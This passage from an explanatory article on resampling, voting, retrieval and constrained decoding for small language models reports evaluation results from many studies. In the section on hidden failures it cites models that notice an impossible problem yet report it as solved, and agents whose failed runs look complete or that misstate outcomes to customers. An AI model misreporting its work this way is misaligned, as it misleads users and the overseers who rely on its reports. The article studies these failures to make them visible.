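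A developer can plot the same trade-off for a real system using the rejection curve that Fadeeva and colleagues describe. The curve shows how the average quality of the remaining answers changes as the program discards more of them, starting with the most doubtful. To score the ordering, Fadeeva and colleagues divide the area between this curve and the one for random rejection by the area a perfect ordering would gain. A score of 1 means the program always discards the worst answers first, and 0 means it does no better than discarding at random.

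Models can also learn to decline to answer without resampling. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, compares two OpenAI models of undisclosed size on SimpleQA.

| Model | No answer | Right | Wrong | Accuracy when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | 46% |

Per hundred questions, the newer model gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones than the older model. It would still rank lower on a leaderboard that counts only right answers. OpenAI also argues that recognizing when to decline may sometimes be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in that language, while one with some ability must estimate whether it can answer correctly. Current small models don't reliably decline questions they can't answer,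 as the 80% hallucination rate of Qwen3.5 4B shows, so checking whether several attempts agree is a useful substitute.

### Answers that depend on a supplied text

Resampling is more promising when the prompt contains the answer, because a checker can compare the output with its source. The model doesn't have to remember the answer, but a summary, a translation or an answer about a warranty can still contradict the source. If each sentence of a summary independently has a 10% chance of including an unsupported claim, a five-sentence summary has none 59% of the time. Among four independent summaries, at least one has none 97% of the time, and a perfect checker would find it.

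Voting makes less use of the source because it compares the attempts only with one another. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested votes of three on questions about legal documents with four models, not all of them small, including Gemini-3.5-Flash. On 30 test items, voting over repeated runs of an identical prompt changed accuracy by between −0.40 and +0.41 percentage points. Voting over three differently designed prompts raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points. But on 93 other items, it lowered accuracy by 1.02 points for one model and 0.65 for another.

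Reranking whole texts has mixed results. In the speech experiments by Ugan and colleagues, no practical selector improved translations much or summaries at all. But their scores measured overall quality, so a summary could score well while containing an unsupported claim. Choosing only for faithfulness could favor a summary that copies one sentence from the source, which adds no unsupported claims but leaves out nearly everything else.

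A small model can check answers against a source text. *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models* (Cheung, 2025) used Qwen2 (1.5 billion parameters) and MiniCPM (2.4 billion) to check answers against the staff handbook of the retailer Lane Crawford. The dataset had just over 100 questions, each with a correct, a partly correct and a wrong answer. For example, if the handbook lists a shop's opening hours as 9 to 5, Sunday to Saturday, the partly correct answer has the right hours but gives the days as Monday to Friday.

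The program splits the answer into sentences and gives each one to both models, along with the question and the relevant passage. Each model's score is the probability that its first token is "yes". The program puts the two models' scores on a common scale, averages them for each sentence, and combines the sentence scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if any sentence has a low score. With sentence scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.63 and the harmonic mean is 0.25.

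Cheung measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of correct answers accepted. All the methods he tried scored at least 0.89 at separating correct answers from completely wrong ones. Separating correct from partly correct answers was harder, and the two-model method scored highest, at 0.81. That was about 11% better than asking ChatGPT and 6.6% better than scoring the answer without splitting it. But accepting every answer would score 0.67 on that task, because half of the answers were correct. Cheung also chose the thresholds that gave the best scores on the same data, so scores on new questions would probably be lower.

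Cheung tested detection and did not use the scores to choose among several attempts, but the results suggest how the checker would do in a retry loop. At its most precise setting, Qwen2 alone accepted 56% of correct answers, and 89% of the answers it accepted were correct. The test had equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so Qwen2 must have accepted about 7% of the wrong ones. Filtering at those rates would multiply the odds of a correct answer by about eight. Partly correct answers would get through more often, and these are probably the more common mistake when a model is given the right passage.

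### Retrieval adds the missing fact

If the model doesn't know a fact, the direct remedy is to supply it. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents or the web for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. This raises the chance that each attempt is correct, whereas resampling draws more attempts at the same low chance.

Fan and colleagues trained four small models with reinforcement learning to answer questions by writing their own search results from memory. On 200 questions from SimpleQA, they compared the models' answers using these invented results with their answers using real ones.

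| Model | From memory | With real search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.5% | 45.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 51.0% |

With search, the 3B Qwen model did as well as the 7B one, and far better than any of the four models did from memory. Resampling could hardly achieve this. Even if the 3B Llama model had a 4.5% chance of answering each question correctly, it would need 14 attempts per question to reach 45.5% coverage, and then a selector that could always pick out a correct answer. Since the chance is probably near zero for many questions, it would actually need many more attempts.

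Retrieval does not always help. On the six easier benchmarks, up to three real searches per question raised the trained Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 30.2% to 47.9%, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 43.1% to 35.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that real search results differ too much from the text Llama had learned to write for itself. A search can also return an irrelevant or false passage, and a model may misread a good one.

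Searching only when the model is unsure can avoid some of this harm. Fan and colleagues always made the first search real, then searched again only if the model's next-token probabilities became more spread out as it wrote its query. Compared with making every search real, this cut Llama-3.1-8B's average number of searches from 2.6 to 1.5 and raised its accuracy from 40.2% to 41.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it cut searches from 2.6 to 1.9, but accuracy fell from 46.8% to 43.4%.

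Disagreement between attempts could trigger a search in the same way. The model would then search on most questions it would otherwise guess at, and answer from memory when its attempts agree. But its attempts would also agree on a falsehood it had learned, so no search would be triggered. Questions where a wrong answer would have serious consequences should therefore always go to retrieval.

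## Does resampling fix malformed, over-long and off-topic output?

A missing bracket, unlike a wrong birth year, can be detected from the text alone. A parser, a program that reads text according to fixed rules, finds it almost instantly. Resampling therefore works best on malformed output, because the parser accepts nearly every well-formed attempt and rejects nearly every malformed one.

### What retrying does to form and to content

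Suppose a model produces valid JSON in 70% of its attempts at a prompt, and 80% of the valid outputs have correct content. The probability that three independent attempts all produce invalid JSON is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

| Maximum attempts | No valid output | Valid and correct | Valid but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 56.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 9.0% | 72.8% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 77.8% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 79.8% | 20.0% |

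Retrying removes nearly all the format failures, but the share of valid outputs with correct content stays at 80%, because a parser does not check content.

This arithmetic assumes that format errors occur at random, which is often untrue. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for JSON documents that match a schema, a formal list of fields and their types. A single attempt was valid 68.3% of the time. If every schema had that success rate, ten attempts would all fail on about one task in 100,000. But drawing ten attempts and dropping the invalid ones gave a valid document on only 84.5% of tasks, so all ten failed on about 15%.

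Smaller models show the same pattern. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. The format failures persisted across three temperatures, with three samples at each. A typical failure was a price written as the text "4.98" where the schema required a number.

How often a small model's output is valid depends heavily on the schema. For *JSONSchemaBench*, Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 real schemas and ran Llama-3.2-1B on them with greedy decoding. Its output was valid for 90% of function-call schemas, 65% of general ones with 10 to 30 fields, and 13% of those with 100 to 500 fields.

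A better prompt can sometimes fix a formatting error that a model makes repeatedly. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, asked Gemma 2 9B to answer 1,319 grade-school maths problems in JSON. The model put every answer inside a markdown fence, the row of backquotes that marks a block of code, so the parser rejected all of them, although 88.4% were correct. Repeating the greedy run would have produced the same fences. An instruction that forbade fences raised the share of answers that were both correct and parseable from 0% to about 80% on a separate set of problems.

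Many retry loops add the parser's error message to the prompt, which changes the next attempt's chance of success. The message is useful only if it lists every error. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) studied such a loop with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models of undisclosed size. Of 681 outputs that failed because of a markdown fence, only 48% were valid once the fence was removed. The rest also broke another rule, usually a field-length limit, that the error message did not mention. A loop can therefore need one retry to fix the fence and another to fix the length.

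### Blocking invalid tokens instead

Constrained decoding prevents format errors during generation. At each step, a program finds the tokens that could still lead to valid output, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. This is called masking. For example, if the schema requires a price to be a number, the program blocks the opening quotation mark, so the model cannot write the price as text.

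In Chavan's tests, all five models produced 100% valid outputs with masking, compared with 79% to 100% without it, depending on the model. One of the two masking programs slowed generation by less than 4%. Masking is better than retrying for fixing form alone, because it needs only one attempt and also works on prompts where the model would never produce valid output by itself.

Masking programs don't support every schema, though. The best program that Geng and colleagues tested produced valid output for 41% of the schemas with 100 to 500 fields. Some programs rejected schemas or ran out of time, and others failed to enforce some of the rules without reporting an error. Verma adds that a schema cannot express some checks that compare fields, such as whether a stated count matches the number of items listed. A developer still needs to validate the output after generation and retry if it fails.

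### How masking changes the answer

Masking can make an unlikely answer common. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar allows all 16 strings that start with 1 but only 00000 among those that start with 0. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half the time and must then finish with four more zeros, so it writes 00000 half the time instead of once in 32.

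1. At the first step, both digits can lead to a valid string, so the program blocks nothing. Half of all outputs start with 0.
2. After a 0, only 00000 is possible, so the program blocks the digit 1 at each of the next four steps.
3. The output is therefore 00000 half of the time, and each of the other 16 valid strings appears 1/32 of the time.

The model gave all 17 valid strings the same probability, so 00000 should appear 1/17 of the time, or 5.9%. Masking made it more than eight times as common. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that the program commits to an opening even when that opening's most probable continuations are invalid.

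Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a model is about to write "89,000" in a field that allows only digits. The program blocks the comma, the model writes an extra zero instead, and the result is 890000, which is valid but ten times too large.

Rejection sampling, which is what a retry loop does, avoids this distortion by generating complete outputs without a mask and discarding the invalid ones. In the example, each valid string has probability 1/32 and all valid strings together have 17/32, so each makes up 1/17 of the accepted outputs. In general, if Z is the probability that an attempt is valid, a valid output x with probability p(x) makes up p(x)/Z of the accepted outputs. Because Z is the same for every valid output, the odds between any two of them don't change. It takes 1/Z attempts on average to get a valid output, which is 1.9 here but 100 if only 1% of attempts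 are valid.

Weighted methods use a mask but keep track of how much it interfered. At each step, the program records the total probability of the allowed tokens, and the product of these numbers is the attempt's weight. For 00000, the total is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so its weight is 1/16. Every other valid string has a weight of 1. If the program draws many masked attempts and picks one in proportion to its weight, the probability of 00000 is

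(1/2 × 1/16) / (1/2 × 1/16 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/17

which is the correct value.

Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights during generation. It extends several partial attempts side by side, drops those with low weights and copies those with high ones. In an example from Lipkin and colleagues, no word may exceed five letters, and one attempt so far reads "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Hardly any token that the limit allows would make sense next, so the attempt's weight falls sharply and the program will probably drop it.

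Checking every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 at each step can be slow. Adaptive weighted rejection sampling, the method that Lipkin and colleagues propose, draws one token and checks it. If the token is invalid, the program removes it from the list and draws again. It usually has to check only two or three tokens. After finding a valid one, it continues drawing until it finds a valid token again, and estimates the total probability of the allowed tokens as

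(1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of tokens it rejected in both rounds and ψ is the combined probability of those it rejected in the first. Suppose there is one invalid token with probability 0.6 and one valid token with probability 0.4. The estimate is then 1, 0.5 or 0.2, with probabilities of 16%, 24% and 60%. These average 0.4, the true value.

Grammar-aligned decoding tries to correct each token choice directly. The ideal rule multiplies a token's probability by the chance that the model would produce valid output if it continued freely from there. In the example, this gives the first digit 0 a probability of 1/17. For a real model, calculating that chance exactly takes too much computation. ASAp, a method described in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), starts with estimates that are too high and lowers them each time a sample runs into an invalid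 opening. Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor on 1,000 unmasked outputs per grammar. Their corrected distribution was on average four to five times closer to the ideal one than plain masking was, by a standard measure of difference. Their method took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

Lipkin and colleagues compared these approaches on Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks that included writing JSON and SQL database queries.

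| Method | Valid JSON | Seconds | Correct SQL | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain attempt | 68.3% | 2.4 | 53.0% | 0.8 |
| One constrained attempt | 78.1% | 3.8 | 56.9% | 1.1 |
| Ten plain attempts, invalid ones dropped | 84.5% | 6.2 | 60.0% | 2.8 |
| Five weighted attempts | 90.3% | 10.5 | 60.8% | 5.3 |

The constrained attempts did not reach 100% valid JSON because the check could detect only some violations before the document was complete. On SQL, weighting gained less than a point over dropping invalid attempts and took nearly twice as long. The times come from a graphics processor that generated all the attempts together, so ten attempts on a phone would take much longer in comparison.

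Constraining the model's output works better than resampling when the program can tell at every step whether the text so far can still be completed validly. On a task that required text to match a pattern, one constrained attempt succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% for sampling ten unconstrained answers and discarding the invalid ones.

### Does masking make small models less accurate?

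In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each, in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. In one condition Ray asked for JSON in the prompt, and in the other a mask enforced a schema with room only for the answer.

| Result | Prompt asks for JSON | Mask enforces schema |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
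| Malformed | 38.5% | under 0.1% |

Using a mask to enforce JSON made nearly every output valid but did not produce more correct answers. Among valid outputs, 19.5% were correct when the prompt only asked for JSON and 11% when the mask enforced it. Retrying without a mask until the output was valid would probably have kept that share closer to 19.5%, although the problems that need several retries may also be harder.

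Ray also asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Without a mask, every entry was valid and 91.5% were correct. With the mask, every entry was still valid, but only 48% were correct. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. A mask that blocked only invalid tokens would have blocked almost nothing, so the program may have imposed more than the schema required, such as a fixed field order or fixed spacing. Ray does not establish the cause.

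In experiments by Geng and colleagues, however, masking raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on grade-school maths from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the program. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that masking lowered the same model's score on a different task by 25.3 points, but lowered Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. Asking for JSON in the prompt led to changes ranging from a loss of 3.4 points to a gain of 5.7 across the three models tested.

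Part of the difference may be whether the model can reason before it answers. Geng and colleagues' schema put a reasoning field before the answer field. In a smaller study of four models, Ray found that 26.8% of answers were both valid and correct with an answer-only schema, and 36.5% with a schema that included a rationale field. The figure rose to 40.7% when the model first solved the problem freely and then put its answer into the required format. These figures are rough because each model was tested on only 20 problems of each type, but the last approach is easy to try.

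Masking seems able to help small models more than large ones, but also to harm them more. *Lost in Space* (2025) found that small models produce invalid output more often and are more sensitive to the choice of format. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026), masking helped Gemma-2-2B more than it helped Qwen-2.5-32B when the grammar matched the code the task required.

A mask cannot make a model understand the task. Chavan asked Qwen3-0.6B to search the web and then send an email. It called only the search function, with or without a mask, and the schema allowed a single call. Llama-3.2-1B called both functions under one of the masking programs, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." In *Brief Is Better* (2026), a constraint forced models to name an existing function, but without reasoning first, a 1.5B model still chose the wrong one 24.5% of the time and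 a 7B model 9.5%.

### A million steps without an error

The most striking success for filtering by form is on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose every move correctly.

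They used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, and gave it a separate prompt for each move. Each prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise on every other turn, and on the turns between to make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt.

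For each move, the program sampled one answer at temperature 0 and further answers at 0.1. It discarded answers that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format, and counted the rest as votes. It kept sampling until one answer led every other by three votes.

If a single vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability

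p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

This is the worst case, because wrong votes do less harm when they are split among different answers. The error rate for answers of normal length was around one in 1,000. The table shows the formula's results for p = 0.999.

| Required lead | Chance of an error on one move | Chance of no error in 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
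| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A model that is right on only 90% of moves would need a lead of eight votes for a 95% chance of a perfect run. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would need only a few more votes per move.

The run had zero errors. Most moves needed only the first three votes, but one, move 10,241, took 18 rounds. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as the top disk and put disk 13 on it. Disk 2 was on top. Several attempts shared this error, but the right answer won because it was still more common.

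The result does not carry over directly to most uses of a small model. The experiment had several properties that writing an email to a customer, for example, lacks. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow instructions. Each step was tiny and had one correct answer, and a program could check whether the sampled answers matched exactly. The researchers could also estimate the error rate in advance, because an ordinary program can compute every correct move.

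### Should a program discard a malformed answer or repair it?

Meyerson and colleagues first tried to save malformed answers with a parser that corrected common mistakes, such as a missing final bracket. They then used the first two votes on every move to compare it with a strict parser that rejected such answers.

They counted the moves on which both votes were wrong. If errors were independent, a one-in-1,000 error rate would produce about one such move in the whole puzzle. There were many more with the repairing parser and a limit of 2,048 tokens, and fewer with the strict parser and a shorter limit. That reduction matters more than the average error rate, which barely changed, because shared errors can win a vote.

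The likely reason is that malformed answers came from confused reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues print one answer in which the model tried to move a disk that had another on top of it. It therefore found three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same arguments until it reached the token limit. Repairing the format of such an answer would only have let a confused answer count as a vote. The strict parser also checked that the new position included each of the 20 disks exactly once, which is partly a test of content, so form alone may not explain all of the improvement.

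Discarding answers need not raise the total cost. Meyerson and colleagues estimate the cost of a run as

c × s × k / (v × (2p − 1))

where c is the cost of one answer, s the number of steps, k the required lead, v the share of answers that pass the filter, and p the accuracy of those that pass. For example, suppose that discarding 5% of answers raises p from 0.99 to 0.999. For a 95% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle, the required lead then falls from four to three, and the total cost falls by about 22%.

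On other tasks, malformed answers are as good as well-formed ones. The fenced answers from Gemma 2 9B were right 88.4% of the time, and discarding them would have left no answers at all. In Ray's figures for JSON without a mask, about 20% of both the valid and the malformed outputs were right overall. On two-step arithmetic, 43% of the malformed outputs contained the right answer, compared with 10% of the valid ones, so a retry loop would have discarded the better answers. One possible reason for the gap is that the models broke the format when they wrote out their working, which also helped them get the sum right.

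A developer can decide whether to repair or discard malformed answers by repairing those in a small labelled sample and comparing their accuracy with that of the well-formed ones. If the repaired answers are clearly worse, malformed answers should be discarded. Repairs should be limited to mechanical changes, such as stripping a code fence or adding a bracket. Filling in a missing date with a default value hides the omission and adds false information.

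### Length and repetition

A length filter needs only a word or token count, so a program can reject an answer as soon as it exceeds the limit, without generating the rest. Cutting the text off at the limit also keeps the answer within it, but may remove the conclusion or leave a JSON object without its closing brace.

Retrying helps only if some attempts are short enough. If the model writes six paragraphs every time, the developer has to change the instructions.

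Long answers can also be less accurate. In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, the error rate rose to about 10% once an answer exceeded roughly 700 tokens, a hundred times the rate for shorter answers. Every move was about equally simple, so an unusually long answer probably meant that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When questions vary in difficulty, a long answer may only mean that the question is hard, so discarding answers over 700 tokens could remove correct answers to the hardest questions.

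This supports discarding unusually long answers, but not always choosing the shortest. If 10% of attempts break off early or refuse to answer, and these are the shortest, then the shortest of five attempts will be a bad one 41% of the time, and the shortest of ten 65% of the time. Ray's comparison of schemas also suggests that forcing a model to be brief can make it less accurate. A safer rule is to reject answers outside a reasonable range of lengths and choose among the rest by something other than length.

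Repetition loops are nearly as easy to detect. A program can list every sequence of four consecutive words and compute the share that are distinct. A 200-word answer that repeats one ten-word sentence 20 times has 197 such sequences, only ten of them distinct, or about 5%. In ordinary prose of that length, nearly all are distinct. The threshold for rejecting an answer should be lower for tables, code and song lyrics, where repetition is normal.

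The repetition filter should run before any selection by likelihood, which can favour looped text. A new sampled attempt may escape the loop.

### Relevance needs a judge

A simple count can't show whether an answer addresses the question. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return worn shoes, and the model explains how to return unworn ones. Nearly all the important words in that answer also appear in the question, compared with almost none in a correct reply such as "No, only unused items", so a filter based on keywords or similarity would probably accept the off-topic answer.

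A judge model can check whether an answer is on topic by comparing it with the question. This is easier than checking facts, because the judge can recognize that an answer is about the wrong shoes without knowing the shop's rules. But judging takes an extra model run for each attempt, and the judge makes mistakes. If the judge is the same small model that wrote the answer, it may misread the question in the same way.

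Like any fallible check, a judge is least reliable on prompts that the model usually gets wrong. If the judge accepts 95% of relevant answers and 30% of off-topic ones, and nine in ten of the model's answers to a prompt are off topic, 74% of the accepted answers will be off topic.

The format and length checks should run first, so that the judge only has to assess attempts that pass both. Suppose 90% of attempts are well formed, 80% are short enough and 85% are relevant, and that these properties are independent. The judge then has to assess only 72% of attempts. About 61% meet all three requirements, so even with a judge that makes no mistakes, three attempts all fail about 6% of the time.

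## How does resampling hide failures, and how can they be made visible?

When a small model gets one attempt and returns malformed output, the program stops with an error and somebody investigates. If the software retries instead, the user gets a valid reply a few seconds later and may never learn that anything failed. That reply can also be wrong. In the earlier example of a retry loop with a fallible check, extra attempts raised the share of wrong answers from 14% to 34% and almost eliminated "no answer" results.

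The table lists five ways in which failures disappear, and the number that would reveal each one.

| Cause | What the user sees | What happened | Revealing number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The log keeps only the chosen answer | A valid reply, slightly late | Two attempts failed before the third passed | Attempts per answer |
| A retry replaces a crash or refusal | A confident answer | The model declined, then guessed | Rejections by cause, and the error rate of the answers that followed |
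| A demonstration shows the best of many tries | One impressive result | Nine worse results went in the bin | First-attempt success rate |
| A report presents coverage as accuracy | "94% solved" | At least one of 20 attempts succeeded | Accuracy of the answer actually returned |
| One check both selects and grades | A pass rate near 100% | The check had already removed everything it could catch | Error rate on an independently labelled sample |

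### Refusals and crashes that become answers

Retry software often treats a refusal as a failed attempt. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) shows why this is risky. It tested models on 30 deliberately flawed problems, where the right response is to reject the problem. Claude Opus 5, a large model, rejected 23, 26 and 29 of them in three runs, so it failed to reject 7, 4 and 1. A program that retried every rejection, with up to three attempts in all, would have accepted answers to at least 7 of the 30 problems and possibly as many as 12. Where an answer replaced a rejection, the user would see no sign that the model had first noticed the flaw.

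Dropping blocked runs from the statistics hides failures in a similar way. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested models on jobs that require a series of dependent calls to other software. A safety filter blocked 87.8% of one model's runs, and the model passed 90.9% of the rest. Wan and colleagues disclosed both figures and left the model out of their ranking. If they had published only the pass rate, readers would have seen a success rate of 91% for a system that completed about 11% of its runs.

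Silent retries are hard to document because unlogged attempts leave no evidence. Some retries are reasonable. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, resend a request up to five times if the server returns one of three temporary error codes. They state this rule in the paper and count any remaining system errors as failures. A server fault is not evidence of how good the model's answer is, so retrying after one hides less than retrying after a wrong answer.

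### At least one success, or success every time

A demonstration is the simplest case of reporting the best of several tries. A model that succeeds 7% of the time has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and a viewer who sees only that success can't tell the model from a reliable one. OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-2 by printing the number of tries next to each sample.

Coverage has the same weakness when someone presents it as reliability. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. For one task with success rate p,

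pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 99.999999% of the time, but all eight succeed only 43% of the time. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o, then a leading model, had a pass^8 (the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed) below 25%.

*The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) criticizes the industry's reliance on pass@k for agents that have to work on the first attempt. Its example is an agent that scores 97% on pass@3 and about 34% on pass^3. The formulas give both numbers for an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on every task, so the gap alone doesn't point to anything unusual about the agent. Publishing the 70% as well would prevent most of the confusion.

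Several recent studies report both measures. Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund or changing a booking, and ran each task 20 times. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) used eight runs per task.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Average attempt | At least one succeeds | All succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks | Qwen3.5-9B | 20 | 5.7% | 29.2% | 0% |
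| Business tasks | Kimi-K3 | 20 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Business tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Business tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 20 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| Financial audits | Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 | 69% | 87% | 44% |

Qwen3.5-9B, the only small model in the table, solved 148 of the 507 tasks at least once but none of them every time. Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra are far larger and have almost the same single-attempt accuracy as each other, but Kimi-K3's failures look much more random. Kimi-K3 would therefore gain more from resampling with a good selector, but without one it would be the less predictable of the two.

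Coverage also makes weak models look closer to strong ones. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. The share of tasks with at least one success ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3% across the models, while the share with five successes ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. GPT-5.4-mini, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed, scored 26.3 points lower when all five attempts had to succeed than it did on an average attempt, while the strongest models scored 1.8 to 3.8 points lower. In the command-line tests by Suvarna and colleagues, the gap between Tmax-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.2 shrank from 17.7 points with one attempt to 8.0 with 32. Neither result shows that a user of the small model would receive a correct answer more often, because pass@k "does not select a final response" (*EHR-RobustGym*, 2026). In that paper's test on clinical records, Qwen3-32B answered 8.4% of questions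 correctly at least once in four runs and 0.4% in all four.

Published values of pass^k are not always comparable. The usual estimator, set out in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), divides the number of all-successful groups of k attempts by the number of possible groups:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where c of n attempts succeeded. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies it to an agent with 8 successes in 10 trials and gets a pass^8 of 2.2%, which it describes as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8^8, or 17%. The estimator is correct on average, but on one task with k close to n it is extremely noisy. Nine successes would have given 20%, and ten would have given 100%. Li and colleagues use (c/n)^k instead, which gives 17% here but tends to be too high on average. The last column of the table avoids the issue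 for their tasks by simply counting those with 20 successes out of 20.

A model that passes every test may still fail sometimes. If its success rate on a task is 95%, it will pass 20 out of 20 attempts 36% of the time. Rare failures are even easier to miss. If 1% of replies to a prompt are harmful, a single test misses the problem 99% of the time. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that every model it tested had a high safety score under shallow testing but sometimes failed under repeated sampling.

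If a system already retries or votes, the developer should calculate pass^k from its final outputs, counting each complete run as one attempt. Otherwise, pass^k measures only the small model and leaves out the effect of the selector.

### When one check both selects and grades

In a retry loop, every returned answer has passed the check, so running the same check again gives a score of 100%, whether or not the answers are correct. Best-of-N scores are also inflated, but less severely. Suppose eight attempts are equally good and a judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will on average be 1.4 points above the true quality, because it belongs to the attempt whose error raised its score the most. Stroebl and colleagues could detect false positives only because they graded programs with more tests than they had used to select them.

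Li and colleagues counted how many failed runs would have looked complete to a plausible but weak check. Of the 121,680 runs they took from 12 models, 79,853 had failed according to a full comparison of the final database with the correct one.

| Simpler check | Failed runs that pass it |
|---|---|
| The agent ended with a closing message and no open question | 84.9% |
| It also used a tool that changes a record | 80.9% |
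| In addition, the last tool response showed no error | 67.2% |

If every successful run also passed the first check, a developer who relied on that check would report a success rate of 90%, when the true rate was 34%. Retrying until a run passed the check would barely help, since most failed runs pass it the first time.

A stricter check can still miss part of what the user receives. For 477 of the 507 tasks, Li and colleagues compare only the database, so an agent that issues a refund and then tells the customer it refused would pass. Wan and colleagues checked both the stored data and the final answer. They counted 219 failures on their longest jobs, after removing groups of tasks that no model could pass. In 169 of these, the agent left all the data correct but returned a wrong or incomplete answer. Nearly all 169 came from two of the simulated environments, so the proportion may be very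 different elsewhere. The agents asked for clarification or reported that they were blocked in only 7 of the 219 failed runs.

### Gains that depend on the test

Published results can also hide failures because of the tests that researchers chose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability* (Jerge and Evans, 2025) surveys how researchers evaluate methods that aim to make a model more reliable without changing it. The studies used such different models and benchmarks that their results were hard to compare.

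Jerge and Evans then compared six methods across several models and benchmarks. The methods included majority voting (usually called self-consistency), step-by-step reasoning, two ways of searching through possible lines of reasoning, and a debate between copies of a model. Their summary, *TMLR: Inference-time Methods for LLM Reliability*, reports that every method lowered accuracy on at least one benchmark. Only GSM8K and a document-merging task showed an average improvement for all six methods. On each of the other benchmarks, at least one method made at least one model worse.

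Yang and colleagues, Song and colleagues, and Mirzaei all used GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and a method that helps on those may not help a shop answer its customers. Jerge and Evans also found that methods with large gains on weaker models often did nothing for better ones, so a developer who upgrades the model should test again whether resampling is worth the extra computation. An average gain can also hide harm on most questions, as it did in Bahuguna's tests.

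### Confident errors in radiology

Counting all wrong answers equally can hide the most harmful ones. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had labelled every answer option in advance, marking it as high-risk if acting on it could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement.

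Wind and colleagues measured confidence by repeated sampling. They usually drew 20 answers per question and computed

confidence = 1 − entropy of the answers / log(number of options + 1)

where the extra 1 allows for unusable replies. Confidence is 1 if all the samples agree. They called an answer dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, clinically risky and had a confidence of at least 0.80. On a question with four options and 20 samples, that requires at least 19 samples to agree.

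In a separate experiment with eight of the models, they compared one greedy answer with a majority vote, usually over 20 samples.

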